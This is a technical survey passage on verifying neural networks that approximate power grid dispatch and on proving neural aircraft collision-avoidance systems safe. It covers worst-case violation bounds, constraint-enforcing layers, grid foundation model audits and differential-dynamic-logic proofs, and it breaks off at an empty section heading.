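Suppose a city needs 100 MW. Distant power station A produces electricity for €20 per megawatt-hour, and station B, in the city, for €50. The line from A can carry at most 56 MW. The cheapest permitted dispatch takes 56 MW from A and 44 MW from B and costs €3,320 an hour. In a real grid, power spreads over every path between two points, so the flow on each line depends on all the generators and loads.

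The DC version of the problem, despite its name, is a simplified description of an ordinary alternating-current grid. It holds voltage magnitudes constant and lets only the voltage angles vary, which makes each line's flow a linear function of generation and demand. Standard solvers find the exact optimum of such a problem.

The AC version keeps the full voltage, with a real part vʳ and an imaginary part vⁱ at each bus. The currents iʳ and iⁱ are still linear in the voltages, but the power entering the grid at a bus is a sum of products:

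active power p = vʳiʳ + vⁱiⁱ and reactive power q = vⁱiʳ − vʳiⁱ.

Active power delivers energy, and reactive power supports the voltage. The AC version of the dispatch problem limits both, along with the voltage. Its equations multiply voltages together, which makes the problem non-convex, so a point halfway between two permitted states may be forbidden. A solver can also settle on a solution that is only locally optimal.

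Operators need many solutions quickly, because wind and solar output is uncertain and because they check in advance what would happen if a line or generator failed. The time per solution also varies. In *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), solving the AC problem on a synthetic model of the Texas grid took 24 seconds at normal demand and 83 seconds after demand rose by less than 10 per cent.

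### Searching for the worst demand

Researchers used to judge these networks by their errors on sampled demands. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, instead searched for the demand that causes the largest violation. They trained small networks on the DC problem for seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses. In the input domain, each load varied independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum.

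The network predicts the output of every generator except one. The last generator, at the slack bus, supplies the remaining demand. This guarantees that total generation equals total demand, but the last generator may have to exceed its own limit.

To find the worst case, Venzke and colleagues wrote the trained network as a mixed-integer program, with a binary variable for each unstable ReLU, and had a solver maximise the violation over the whole domain. The result is the exact worst violation if the solver finishes, or an upper limit on it if the solver stops early. The table compares the results with the worst violation among the 100,000 sampled demands, averaged over five networks per grid.

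| Buses | Generator limits: worst sampled (MW) | Generator limits: worst case (MW) | Line limits: worst sampled (MW) | Line limits: worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

The worst-case violation was on average 6.7 times the worst violation among the samples, and 32.7 times for line limits on the 118-bus grid. On the same grid, the worst generator violation was 23.5 per cent of the maximum total demand. On the 57-bus grid, the solver found that no demand in the domain overloads a line. In 18 of the 35 networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the slack bus, where the errors of all the other predictions add up.

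These guarantees may not hold for every demand, because Venzke and colleagues shortened the search by fixing 56.5 per cent of the ReLUs in the state (active or inactive) that each had for every sampled demand. The solver ignores any demand that would switch one of these ReLUs, so it could miss a worse case. Proving with bound propagation that these ReLUs never switch would close this gap.

The method can also measure how far the network's predictions are from the optimum. Venzke and colleagues added the conditions that define the optimum to the same program, so that the solver searches for the demand where the prediction and the true optimum differ most. On the 118-bus grid, the worst prediction for a single generator was wrong by 266 per cent of that generator's operating range, compared with 35 per cent in the samples. On the 162- and 300-bus grids, the solver did not finish this larger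 program within three hours.

The demands that produced the worst results lay at the edge of the input domain, so certifying a narrower range can improve the guarantees. For three of the grids, Venzke and colleagues kept the same networks, trained on 60 to 100 per cent of maximum load, but certified them only for 68 to 92 per cent. Every worst-case figure fell to less than a fifth of its original value. The operator then needs another method for demands outside the narrower range, including the highest ones.

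### Adding the optimality conditions to training

Venzke and colleagues measured violations but did not train the network to reduce them. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions to the training loss. These conditions link the optimal dispatch to a price for each limit, which is the saving from relaxing that limit by one megawatt. In the city example, the line limit's price is €30 an hour, because one more megawatt of capacity would let A replace B for that megawatt. Among other things, the conditions require a line with spare capacity to have a price of zero.

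A second network predicts the prices, and the loss penalises violations of the conditions. Because the conditions identify the optimum without a solved example, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis could train on 50,000 additional unsolved demands. These serve the same purpose as a PINN's collocation points.

The worst-case generator violation fell from 365 to 133 MW on the 39-bus grid, from 572 to 209 MW on the 118-bus grid and from 1,725 to 696 MW on the 162-bus grid. Worst-case line violations fell by a little over 60 per cent. A simpler penalty, which grew exponentially with generator-limit violations and ignored the other conditions, did slightly better on generator limits for the two larger grids. The full conditions did better on line limits for all three.

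However, training took almost three times as long, and the average error on the 118-bus grid rose from 0.68 to 1.24 per cent. The worst-case excess cost on the 162-bus grid rose from 58 to 69 per cent. The KKT terms are soft constraints, and the remaining 209 MW on the 118-bus grid is still 5 per cent of that grid's maximum demand.

### Worst-case bounds inside the training loop

The AC problem makes the search much harder, because the products of voltages and currents turn the mixed-integer program into a quadratic one. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) recount an earlier attempt on a 39-bus grid in which the solver could not determine the worst line violation within five hours. They point out that many general-purpose verifiers are designed for tiny changes around a single input, whereas a grid operator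 needs a guarantee over the full range of demand. Their method bounds a network's error in reproducing the power-flow equations, on grids of up to 200 buses. It replaces the hard program with an easier one that never underestimates this error, then tightens it step by step.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used bound propagation, which is fast enough to run during training. They compared two designs on grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses.

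The neural network predicts the active power and voltage of each generator. A conventional power-flow solver then calculates the voltages and flows in the rest of the grid. If the solver converges, power balances exactly at every bus. Bound propagation can certify the neural network's outputs but not the line flows or the voltages elsewhere, because it needs a fixed sequence of operations and the solver repeats its calculation until the numbers settle.

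The voltage network predicts the real and imaginary parts of the voltage at every bus. Fixed formulas turn these into currents, line flows and generator outputs, so the verifier can analyze the whole calculation. The verifier also needs only a few of the network's outputs at a time, such as the voltages at the two ends of a line when it checks that line.

The voltage network's weak point is that it cannot guarantee power balance at buses without generators. The predicted voltages imply how much power flows into or out of the grid at each bus. If the bus has a generator, its setting can be adjusted to absorb a discrepancy. A bus that only serves consumers has nothing to adjust, so the predicted voltages may imply that the grid delivers 90 MW where consumers want 100 MW. Giraud and colleagues penalise such mismatches in training, which makes balance at these buses a soft constraint.

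#### How the training works

During training, Giraud and colleagues use bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the violation of each constraint over the whole input domain, and they add the average of these limits to the loss. Unlike an ordinary penalty, which applies only at the sampled demands, this one is based on limits guaranteed to hold for every demand in the domain.

Two kinds of formula need special treatment. Products of voltage and current get straight-line bounds from the same inequalities that ∂-CROWN uses for Burgers' equation. Magnitudes such as √(a² + b²) get an upper limit that is easier to propagate, which is the larger of |a| and |b| plus 0.414 times the smaller. When a = 3 and b = 4, the true magnitude is 5 and the limit is 5.24. The limit is at most about 8 per cent too high.

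Training starts with 50 passes through the data without worst-case terms, then adds penalties for voltages and line currents, and adds penalties for generator power after pass 300. Because power is a product of voltage and current, narrowing the voltage and current ranges first makes the power bounds tighter. Halfway through the 1,000 passes, Giraud and colleagues set half the weights to zero, which makes the network easier to verify.

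After training, they use the stronger verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether any demand can cause a violation above a given threshold. Each check gives only a yes-or-no result, so they adjust the threshold by binary search. When the time limit of 100 or 300 seconds runs out, they report the smallest threshold that the verifier has proved no violation can exceed.

#### The results

The table gives the certified upper limit on each violation, with ordinary training to the left of each arrow and worst-case training to the right. The figures are in per unit (pu), which means multiples of a base value. In these benchmarks, 1 pu is the normal level for voltage and usually 100 MW for power.

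| Constraint | Design | 57 buses | 118 buses | 300 buses | 793 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | Power network | 2.37 → 1.31 | 6.06 → 1.14 | 29.73 → 16.50 | 38.86 → 4.11 |
| Generator active power | Voltage network | 68.89 → 0.73 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 3,820 → 4.66 |
| Generator voltage | Power network | 1.09 → 0.02 | 0.50 → 0 | 2.33 → 0.10 | 2.83 → 0.09 |
| Voltage at any bus | Voltage network | 3.44 → 0.13 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 53 → 0.35 |
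| Generator reactive power | Voltage network | 63.06 → 3.90 | 69.34 → 2.53 | 314.31 → 9.22 | 3,559 → 6.72 |
| Line current | Voltage network | 10.96 → 0 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

Every certified limit fell, many by a factor of ten or more. The smallest reductions, about 45 per cent each, were for the power network's active power on the 57- and 300-bus grids, although the paper's text reports reductions of at least 55 per cent.

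Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first verification of all operational constraints for large AC networks. They verify each constraint by computing an upper bound on how far it can be violated. That bound is zero only for line currents on the 57-bus grid and generator voltages on the 118-bus grid, so the certificate does not rule out violations elsewhere. Voltages normally have to stay within several hundredths of 1 pu, so a guarantee that they stray no more than 0.35 pu beyond their limits is weak. Giraud and colleagues accept that this figure may need to fall further before widespread use.

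The large numbers on the left of the arrows mostly reflect loose bounds. A generator violation of 3,820 pu would be almost 30 times the total demand of the 793-bus grid. In 5,000 test demands, the worst violation of this limit was 0.75 pu with ordinary training and 0.76 pu with worst-case training. The true worst case is therefore between 0.75 and 3,820 pu with ordinary training, and between 0.76 and 4.66 pu with worst-case training. Worst-case training made the network easier to verify, but it is unclear from these figures whether the true worst case improved.

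Averaging violations of the limits in the loss also leaves outliers. In the voltage network for the 118-bus grid, more than 70 per cent of the generator constraints had a certified violation below 0.5 per cent of the generator's capacity, but one generator reached 10.83 per cent.

As in the DC case, shrinking the input domain helped the power network, reducing almost all its certified violations to near zero. The voltage network still had large certified violations even on very small domains, because the bounds on the products remained loose.

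The power balance results matter most for interpreting the voltage network's certificates. Giraud and colleagues consider a mismatch of up to 1 per cent acceptable across the whole system. After worst-case training, their voltage network for the 793-bus grid had a total mismatch of 1.3 per cent for active power and 2.5 per cent for reactive power. Surpluses at some buses cancel shortages at others in these totals. The average mismatch at individual buses was about 15 per cent for active power and 28 per cent for reactive power, up from about 11 and 18 per cent with ordinary training.

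A certificate for line currents therefore applies to a grid with slightly different demands from the real one. If an operator applied the predicted generator settings, the real grid would settle at different voltages and line currents, which the certificate does not cover. For the power network, the solver supplies a consistent state of the grid, but the line currents in that state have no certificate.

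Small voltage errors can cause large current errors. Giraud and colleagues calculate that a voltage error of 0.01 pu across a line with very low reactance (2 × 10⁻⁴ pu) produces a current error of about 50 pu.

The voltage networks ran 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional optimal power flow solver. The power networks, which still need a power-flow solution, ran 40 to 140 times faster. Both came within about 4 per cent of the optimal cost. These comparisons do not meet the standard that McGreivy and Hakim set for differential equations, because the solver was more accurate and the voltage networks did not balance the grid.

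### Forcing the output to obey the limits

Giraud and colleagues argue that remaining violations of generator limits matter less, because an operator can cut a setting back to its limit. But this changes the balance between generation and demand. Hard-constraint layers instead try to correct all the violations together.

Suppose a network for the city example proposes 58 MW from A and 45 MW from B. The total is 103 MW, which is 3 MW too much. Orthogonal projection makes the smallest possible change that restores the balance, measured as straight-line distance, and so takes 1.5 MW from each. The result is 56.5 and 43.5 MW. For any set of linear equations Ay = b with independent rows, the projected output is

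y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b).

The dispatch now balances, but A still exceeds the 56 MW line limit. Reducing A to 56 leaves the city 0.5 MW short. Projecting again gives 56.25 and 43.75, and reducing A again leaves a shortage of 0.25 MW. Each round halves the error, so the dispatch approaches 56 and 44 but never reaches them. A layer that stops after a fixed number of rounds therefore satisfies the constraints only to within a tolerance.

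DC3 (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) has the network predict only some of the variables and calculates the rest from the equations. If the network predicts 58 MW for A, DC3 sets B to 42 MW. It then adjusts both in small steps that preserve the balance until A falls below its limit or the steps run out. For the AC problem, calculating the remaining variables means solving the power-flow equations, and Bhan and colleagues note that DC3 assumes the solution always converges.

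RAYEN (2023) starts from a point well inside the permitted set, such as 50 MW from each of two generators. The network chooses a direction and a distance, and the layer shortens the step if it would cross a limit. For example, a proposed move to 58 and 42 MW would stop at 56 and 44 MW if it met a limit there. This works for both curved and straight limits, as long as the set is convex. RAYEN finds its starting point before deployment, which suits fixed limits, but in optimal power flow the balance equation changes with every demand.

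HardNet (2024) allows linear limits that depend on the input and corrects the output with a single formula. Given the balance equation and the line limit, it turns 58 and 45 directly into 56 and 44. The formula requires independent constraints, so there cannot be more constraints than outputs. Adding a limit on B would make three constraints for two outputs, and the formula would no longer apply. Grids always have this problem, because every generator has its own limits and the outputs must also satisfy the balance equation.

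Exactness depends on three conditions:

- **Feasibility.** If B could produce only 40 MW, the two stations could supply at most 96 MW, and no layer could find a permitted dispatch. Venzke and colleagues left out demands above 100 per cent of the maximum because the DC problem then often had no solution.
- **Convexity.** In a convex set, every point outside has exactly one nearest point inside. AC limits break this rule. A minimum voltage, for example, forbids the interior of a circle, and from its centre every point on the circle is equally near.
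- **Convergence.** Any layer that works by repeated steps has to run until the remaining violation is small enough.

Even an exact layer does not guarantee the cheapest dispatch. If the network proposes 50 and 45 MW, projection changes these to 52.5 and 47.5 MW, which obeys every limit but costs €3,425 an hour, about 3 per cent more than the optimum.

Bhan and colleagues extend projection to the AC problem. They prove that the nearest permitted state is unique if the prediction is within σ/(2M) of a locally optimal state. Here σ measures how independent the active constraints are near that optimum, and M grows with the upper voltage limit and with how strongly the lines connect the buses.

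The condition is hard to check because the optimum is unknown in advance, and Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that σ is unknown too. It can also be strict. With an upper voltage limit of 1.1 pu, a line like the one in Giraud and colleagues' example would make M at least 105,000. Even with σ = 1, the prediction would have to lie within about 0.000005 pu of the optimum.

In experiments the projection did much better than this. With the fine-tuned network, it converged in all 100 test cases on each of four grids, at costs 0.55 to 2.04 per cent above the optimum. The projection uses a conventional optimisation solver, and on a 10,000-bus grid it was about six times faster, measured in solver iterations, than solving the full problem from scratch. This is far less than the thousandfold speedup of a network whose output is not corrected.

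### When the grid changes

Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed grid. If a line fails, the same generator settings produce different flows, so a certificate for line limits no longer applies. Their 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so covering every single-line failure would take 186 further certificates, and covering every two-line failure would take another 17,205.

Grid foundation models address this by taking a description of the grid as input along with the demands. Bhan and colleagues trained GridSFM, a network with 15 million parameters, on 54 grids with 500 to 4,000 buses. Training took about a week on eight graphics processors. Under new operating conditions on those grids, its generation costs were off by 2.45 per cent on average.

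GridSFM did worse on grids that were not in its training data. Bhan and colleagues used its output as a starting point, or warm start, for a conventional solver limited to 600 iterations. On an unfamiliar 10,000-bus grid, none of the 100 test cases converged from the warm start, although all 100 converged from a standard starting point. After GridSFM was trained further on 100 solved examples from that grid, all 100 test cases converged, and the solver needed about a third as many iterations. The same procedure brought almost no gain on an unfamiliar 6,470-bus grid.

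Another difficulty is that the AC problem's permitted states can form separate regions, and the optimum can jump from one to another as demand changes. A neural network is a continuous function, so its output has to pass through the forbidden states in between. Bhan and colleagues therefore fine-tune with an objective that allows violations but penalizes them, which connects the regions. They note that the optimum can still jump.

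#### An audit of three models

The output of a model that reads a description of the grid can depend on how the description is written, as well as on the grid itself. Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026), in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, rewrote grid descriptions without changing the physics, for example by renumbering the buses, reordering the table of lines, or splitting one load into two halves at the same bus. A conventional solver confirmed that the optimum had stayed the same, so a correct model should give the same dispatch.

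Nair and colleagues tested an open version of GridSFM and two other models from 2026, LUMINA and GENCO, with 13 such changes. GridSFM failed all 13 tests on at least one of five grids, and LUMINA failed nine. GENCO failed eight after they excluded differences due to rounding. Renumbering the buses of a 14-bus grid changed one of GridSFM's reactive power predictions by 30 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). That grid is smaller than GridSFM's stated range, but the model also failed this test on grids within the range.

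Copies of the models with random weights failed almost the same tests, so the failures come largely from the models' design. GridSFM assigned some signs according to bus numbers, and LUMINA passed information along each line only in the direction the data file happened to list it. Nair and colleagues removed some failures by sorting the input into a standard order or changing the code, but they could not show that any repair preserved accuracy and feasibility on every grid.

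They also checked the power balance, and none of the GridSFM or LUMINA predictions they tested balanced every bus to within 10 MW and 10 MVAr. Their audit covers version 1.1 of GridSFM, so the results may not carry over to the newer design that Bhan and colleagues describe. The tests can prove that a model is inconsistent, but passing them does not certify anything.

An inconsistent prediction does little harm if it only provides a warm start, because the solver enforces the limits itself. A bad starting point slows the solver or, at worst, makes it fail visibly. The time a warm start can save is limited, because the solver needs some iterations to confirm even a perfect starting point. In Bhan and colleagues' tests, the solver took a median of 26 iterations when started from the exact optimum, 69 from GridSFM's prediction and 232.5 from a standard start.

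All these studies used benchmark grids and simulated demands, and none describes a grid operator dispatching a real grid with a neural network. The closest link to an operator is research at RTE, which runs the French transmission grid. Its researchers have used neural networks to estimate power flows, including flows after one or two failures, according to Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis.

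## Aircraft collision avoidance proved from the equations of motion

A grid certificate covers one dispatch at a time. A collision-avoidance system issues a new advisory every second, and each advisory changes where the aircraft will be when the next one comes. A safety proof therefore has to cover the aircraft's motion as well as the network's outputs.

### The table and the networks

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect a possible collision with another aircraft, the intruder, and advise a manoeuvre. Its developers intend it to replace TCAS II, which often raises false alarms. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for drones, also advises turns. Its five horizontal advisories are weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right and "clear of conflict", which means no manoeuvre is needed.

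The designers compute the advisories in advance, as Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) explain in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They divide all possible encounters into a grid of states and give each advisory a in each state s a score Q(s, a). They repeat this update until the scores settle:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

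R is the immediate reward, which is negative for near collisions, alerts and reversals of direction. T is the probability of being in state s′ a second later, and the sum is over every possible s′. The maximum is over the next advisory a′, and γ discounts future rewards. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the best score.

The table grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe an encounter. ACAS Xu uses seven: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It has one table for each of the five previous advisories, and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 90 million states in each. The latest version of one flight management computer has 512 MB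 of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) proposed replacing the tables with small neural networks that approximate the scores. The design uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine intervals of time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the networks together take up about 3 MB, compared with more than 2 GB for the tables.

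The table version has flown, while the networks exist only in research. By 2019, ACAS Xa was an international standard, and NASA had flown demonstrations of ACAS Xu on its unmanned aircraft Ikhana. Boniol and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu tables as certified and in operation, but Christensen and colleagues call ACAS X a future system that current avionics cannot run. Much of the research on the networks uses VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, open-source systems that Julian and Kochenderfer modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa and Xu.

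In simulated encounters, the 2018 networks performed as well as the table. But when Boniol and colleagues checked five of the 45 networks against every state in the tables, they found many mismatches. The networks' advice matched the table's in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it advises a turn. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as a strong left turn instead of a weak one. The networks were also trained on an early version of the table, so later changes to it could explain some of the mismatches.

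### Sensible advisories that end in a collision

Reluplex, the early solver described in the background section, was tested on these networks in 2017. It proved ten properties, each for some of the networks. Each property concerns a single advisory, for example that the network should advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks.

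Boniol and colleagues later checked the ten properties on the tables themselves, and four of the properties failed on at least one table. Either the tables contain mistakes or the properties do not describe what a good system should do. The proofs for the networks could not reveal this problem because they assumed the properties were correct.

A network can also satisfy every property of this kind and still cause a collision, because none of them constrains the sequence of advisories. Julian and Kochenderfer found an example when they modelled a pilot who may take up to three seconds to respond. The intruder is slightly above, so the network advises a descent. But the pilot is still following an earlier advisory and climbs past the intruder. Now the intruder is below, so the network advises a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend. Each advisory is reasonable when issued, but the aircraft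 stays close to the intruder's altitude. With a rule that blocks a second reversal, their analysis found no such collisions.

### Following every possible encounter

Closed-loop analysis tracks the network and the aircraft together. The aim is to show that no encounter leads to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same time.

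For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible states into 653,600 cells. ReluVal, a verifier based on bound propagation, took 5.5 processor-hours to find every advisory each network could give within each cell. The analysis starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, with every cell marked as possible. For each marked cell and each advisory it might produce, the equations of motion give the region the aircraft could occupy a second later. The analysis marks every cell this region touches, then repeats the step.

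The marked cells never included a near collision, and they stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation. Further steps would only reproduce the same cells, so the result holds for unlimited time.

This works only if the approximation errors stay small, and they tend to grow at every step. Suppose the cells are 10 ft tall and the intruder's relative height rises by exactly 5 ft each second. After one second, a starting range of 0–10 ft becomes 5–15 ft, which overlaps two cells, so the analysis marks both, covering 0–20 ft. A second later it marks 0–30 ft. After 20 seconds it marks 0–210 ft, although the true range is 100–110 ft. Smaller cells reduce the error but take longer to check.

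The network adds another error because it can advise a climb in one corner of a cell and a descent in another, and the analysis then has to treat both advisories as possible throughout the cell. When the marked cells reach a near collision, the cause may be a real danger or an accumulation of such errors, and the method cannot distinguish between them.

HorizontalCAS was harder to verify because turning makes the equations nonlinear. Verification required 74 million cells and 227 processor-hours. Julian and Kochenderfer proved the system safe for exact turn rates, but the proof failed if the rates varied even slightly. They then retrained the networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerts. The proof now held for variations of 0.2 degrees per second, but the new networks alerted more often. The proof failed again when the intruder was as fast as the drone.

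Clavière and colleagues object that this method is not fully sound because it checks the aircraft's positions only at separate instants. Their analysis also covers the time between those instants. They applied it to the five ACAS Xu networks for aircraft at the same altitude. The intruder appears 8,000 ft away and flies in a straight line at 600 ft per second, while the drone flies at 700 ft per second.

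The system chooses one of five advisories each second, so one starting region could split into 5²⁰ regions after 20 seconds, or about 95 trillion. Clavière and colleagues limit this growth by merging nearby regions with the same advisory into one box. The box also contains states that the aircraft cannot reach, which adds to the approximation error. After 12 days of computation, they had proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting states. The proportion was lower, about 75 per cent, for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right. The remaining states may also be safe, but this has not been proved.

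### Turning a proof about motion into a test for the network

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) first prove which actions are safe in each state, without reference to any network, and then check that the network always outputs one of them. This avoids following encounters step by step.

They explain the method with a car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. Suppose the gap between them is p, the rear car closes it at speed w, and its brakes can slow it by at least B. The rear car then needs a gap of at least w²/(2B) to match the front car's speed without hitting it. With w = 10 m/s and B = 5 m/s², that is 10 m. The controller makes a new decision at least every T = 0.1 seconds. Holding speed until the next decision can close the gap by another metre, so it is safe only if the gap is more than 11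 m. Full braking is safe whenever the gap is at least 10 m. These rules form an envelope, which permits a set of actions in each state without choosing between them.

Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that contain differential equations. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of the program α. The safety claim for the car is

start → [(controller; motion)*] p > 0,

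where the asterisk means any number of repetitions. The controller here is the envelope, so the claim covers every permitted choice. The motion part runs the car's equations for up to T seconds and may stop at any moment, so the claim also covers the time between decisions.

The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that remains true throughout. For the car, the invariant is that p is positive and at least w²/(2B). It holds at the start, every permitted action preserves it until the next decision, and no state that satisfies it is a collision. By induction, the car never collides, however long the trip. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the argument.

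A technique called ModelPlex then converts the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action and contains no differential equations. Teuber and colleagues use the verifier to check whether there is a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action violates the formula. If there is no such state, the envelope permits every action the network takes, so the safety proof applies to the network too.

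Like Reluplex's ten properties, this property concerns single inputs and outputs, but the proof in differential dynamic logic shows that it is enough to prevent a collision. The verifier does not have to model the motion, so no error builds up over time.

Most verifiers cannot check the formula directly because it contains squares and products. Teuber and colleagues built a procedure called Mosaic, which puts straight-line bounds around the curves and splits the formula into simpler queries for an existing verifier. For one aircraft network, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, whereas a naive expansion could have produced 39 trillion cases.

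The straight-line bounds can create false counterexamples. Each counterexample from the verifier comes with a region in which no ReLU switches between active and inactive, so the network is a linear function there. An exact solver can check whether the original formula fails in that region. With this check, Mosaic is complete as well as sound, so in principle it always ends with a proof or a genuine counterexample.

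In tests on the car, about 3 per cent of one network's inputs led to unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues retrained it with extra runs from those states. The new network was safe except at very small distances, where they suggest an emergency braking controller. Verification took 124 seconds. They also ran four closed-loop tools on 0.009 per cent of the states. Only one produced a proof, which took 711 seconds and covered a tenth of a second of driving. These tools are built to check safety over a limited time, so the comparison tests them on a task they were not designed for.

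Another test shows why successful simulations are not enough to establish safety. A network trained to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind completed 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input domain. The simulation drew gusts at random and almost never produced the sequences that would have exposed these actions.

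### Results for vertical avoidance

For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe in differential dynamic logic. They tested networks from earlier research on vertical avoidance, each with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. The previous advisory determines which network is used. The input domain covered relative heights up to 8,000 ft, vertical speeds up to 100 ft per second and times of 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near collision, with the intruder flying level.

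| Previous advisory | Result | Run time (hours) | Regions with counterexamples | Time to first counterexample (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
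| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

The run times are for a laptop processor. The longer run times for the unsafe networks include the search for every region with a counterexample. For the "do not climb" network, the straight-line bounds produced false counterexamples, and only the exact check completed the proof.

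In one counterexample, the aircraft is following an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more when the network switches to a strengthened descent of at least 1,500 ft per minute. Six seconds later, the aircraft has a near collision that another advisory would have avoided. In a second counterexample, the network repeats its previous advisory, a descent of at least 2,500 ft per minute, and this also ends in a near collision.

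The two safe networks do not make the system safe. When the "do not climb" network advises a climb, the unsafe network for that advisory takes over one second later. However, the search covers every state from which the envelope can still avoid a collision, including any that the networks would never steer the aircraft into, so the counts do not show how often a real encounter would go wrong.

This also helps explain why Julian and Kochenderfer could prove VerticalCAS safe. They followed only the encounters that their networks could produce, over a narrower range of heights and vertical speeds. Their networks also differed, having five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs.

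### What the proof assumes

The "safe" results depend on the intruder flying level. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for both "safe" networks. These counterexamples treat the advised vertical speeds as relative to the intruder, which is one of two possible readings of the advisories. The model contains only one intruder.

The analysis also leaves out the "clear of conflict" output. It checks only that the manoeuvres a network advises are safe, so a network that failed to give a necessary warning could still pass.

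The pilot has to follow each advisory with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, or a third for a strengthened advisory, until the aircraft reaches the advised speed. The model includes no reaction time, and Julian and Kochenderfer's example shows how much a delay can matter. Their VerticalCAS proof did hold, however, when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², but not by 6.

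The proof assumes that the network receives the true positions and speeds. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed position errors of up to 5 per cent in HorizontalCAS, ReluVal took about a hundred times longer and the proof failed. In many cells, the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so in the analysis it could keep reversing until a near collision. They suggest penalising reversals more heavily or forbidding repeated ones.

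Finally, the theorem treats the network's calculations as exact, whereas a flight computer rounds its results.

### A runtime monitor instead of a proof

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and rely on a runtime monitor, an approach called shielding. The Simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering, pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted one that takes over before the system leaves the region from which it can recover.

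A ModelPlex formula can serve as the monitor. The aircraft's computer evaluates the formula for each new advisory, so engineers do not have to prove in advance that the network always satisfies it. Each evaluation takes a few arithmetic operations and works for a network of any size, whereas the largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 ReLUs. The monitor also stays valid when engineers retrain the network.

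The monitor still depends on the assumptions about the pilot, the sensors and the intruder, because its formula comes from the same model of the motion. The invariant guarantees that a safe fallback exists, but only as long as the model is right.

A cautious model leads to unnecessary interventions. The car's monitor is designed for a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² and stops the network from holding its speed once the gap falls to 11 m. If the real brakes achieve 8 m/s², the car needs only 6.25 m to slow down and can safely hold its speed until the gap falls to 7.25 m, so any intervention between 7.25 and 11 m is unnecessary. Allowing for sensor errors would widen this range.

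For ACAS Xu, Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that switches to a more robust controller when an encounter starts in a state they could not prove safe. These states make up 9.7 per cent of all starting states, and about a quarter of those with an intruder ahead on the left or right. Real encounters may start in them more or less often than these percentages suggest. Some of the switches could be needless, because the network may be safe in states where the proof failed. Needless switches are a serious drawback for a successor to TCAS II, since reducing false alarms is one of its aims.

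A proof and a monitor can also be used together. After retraining, the car's network needed a fallback only at very small distances, so the monitor would rarely have to intervene.

### Keeping the table's answers

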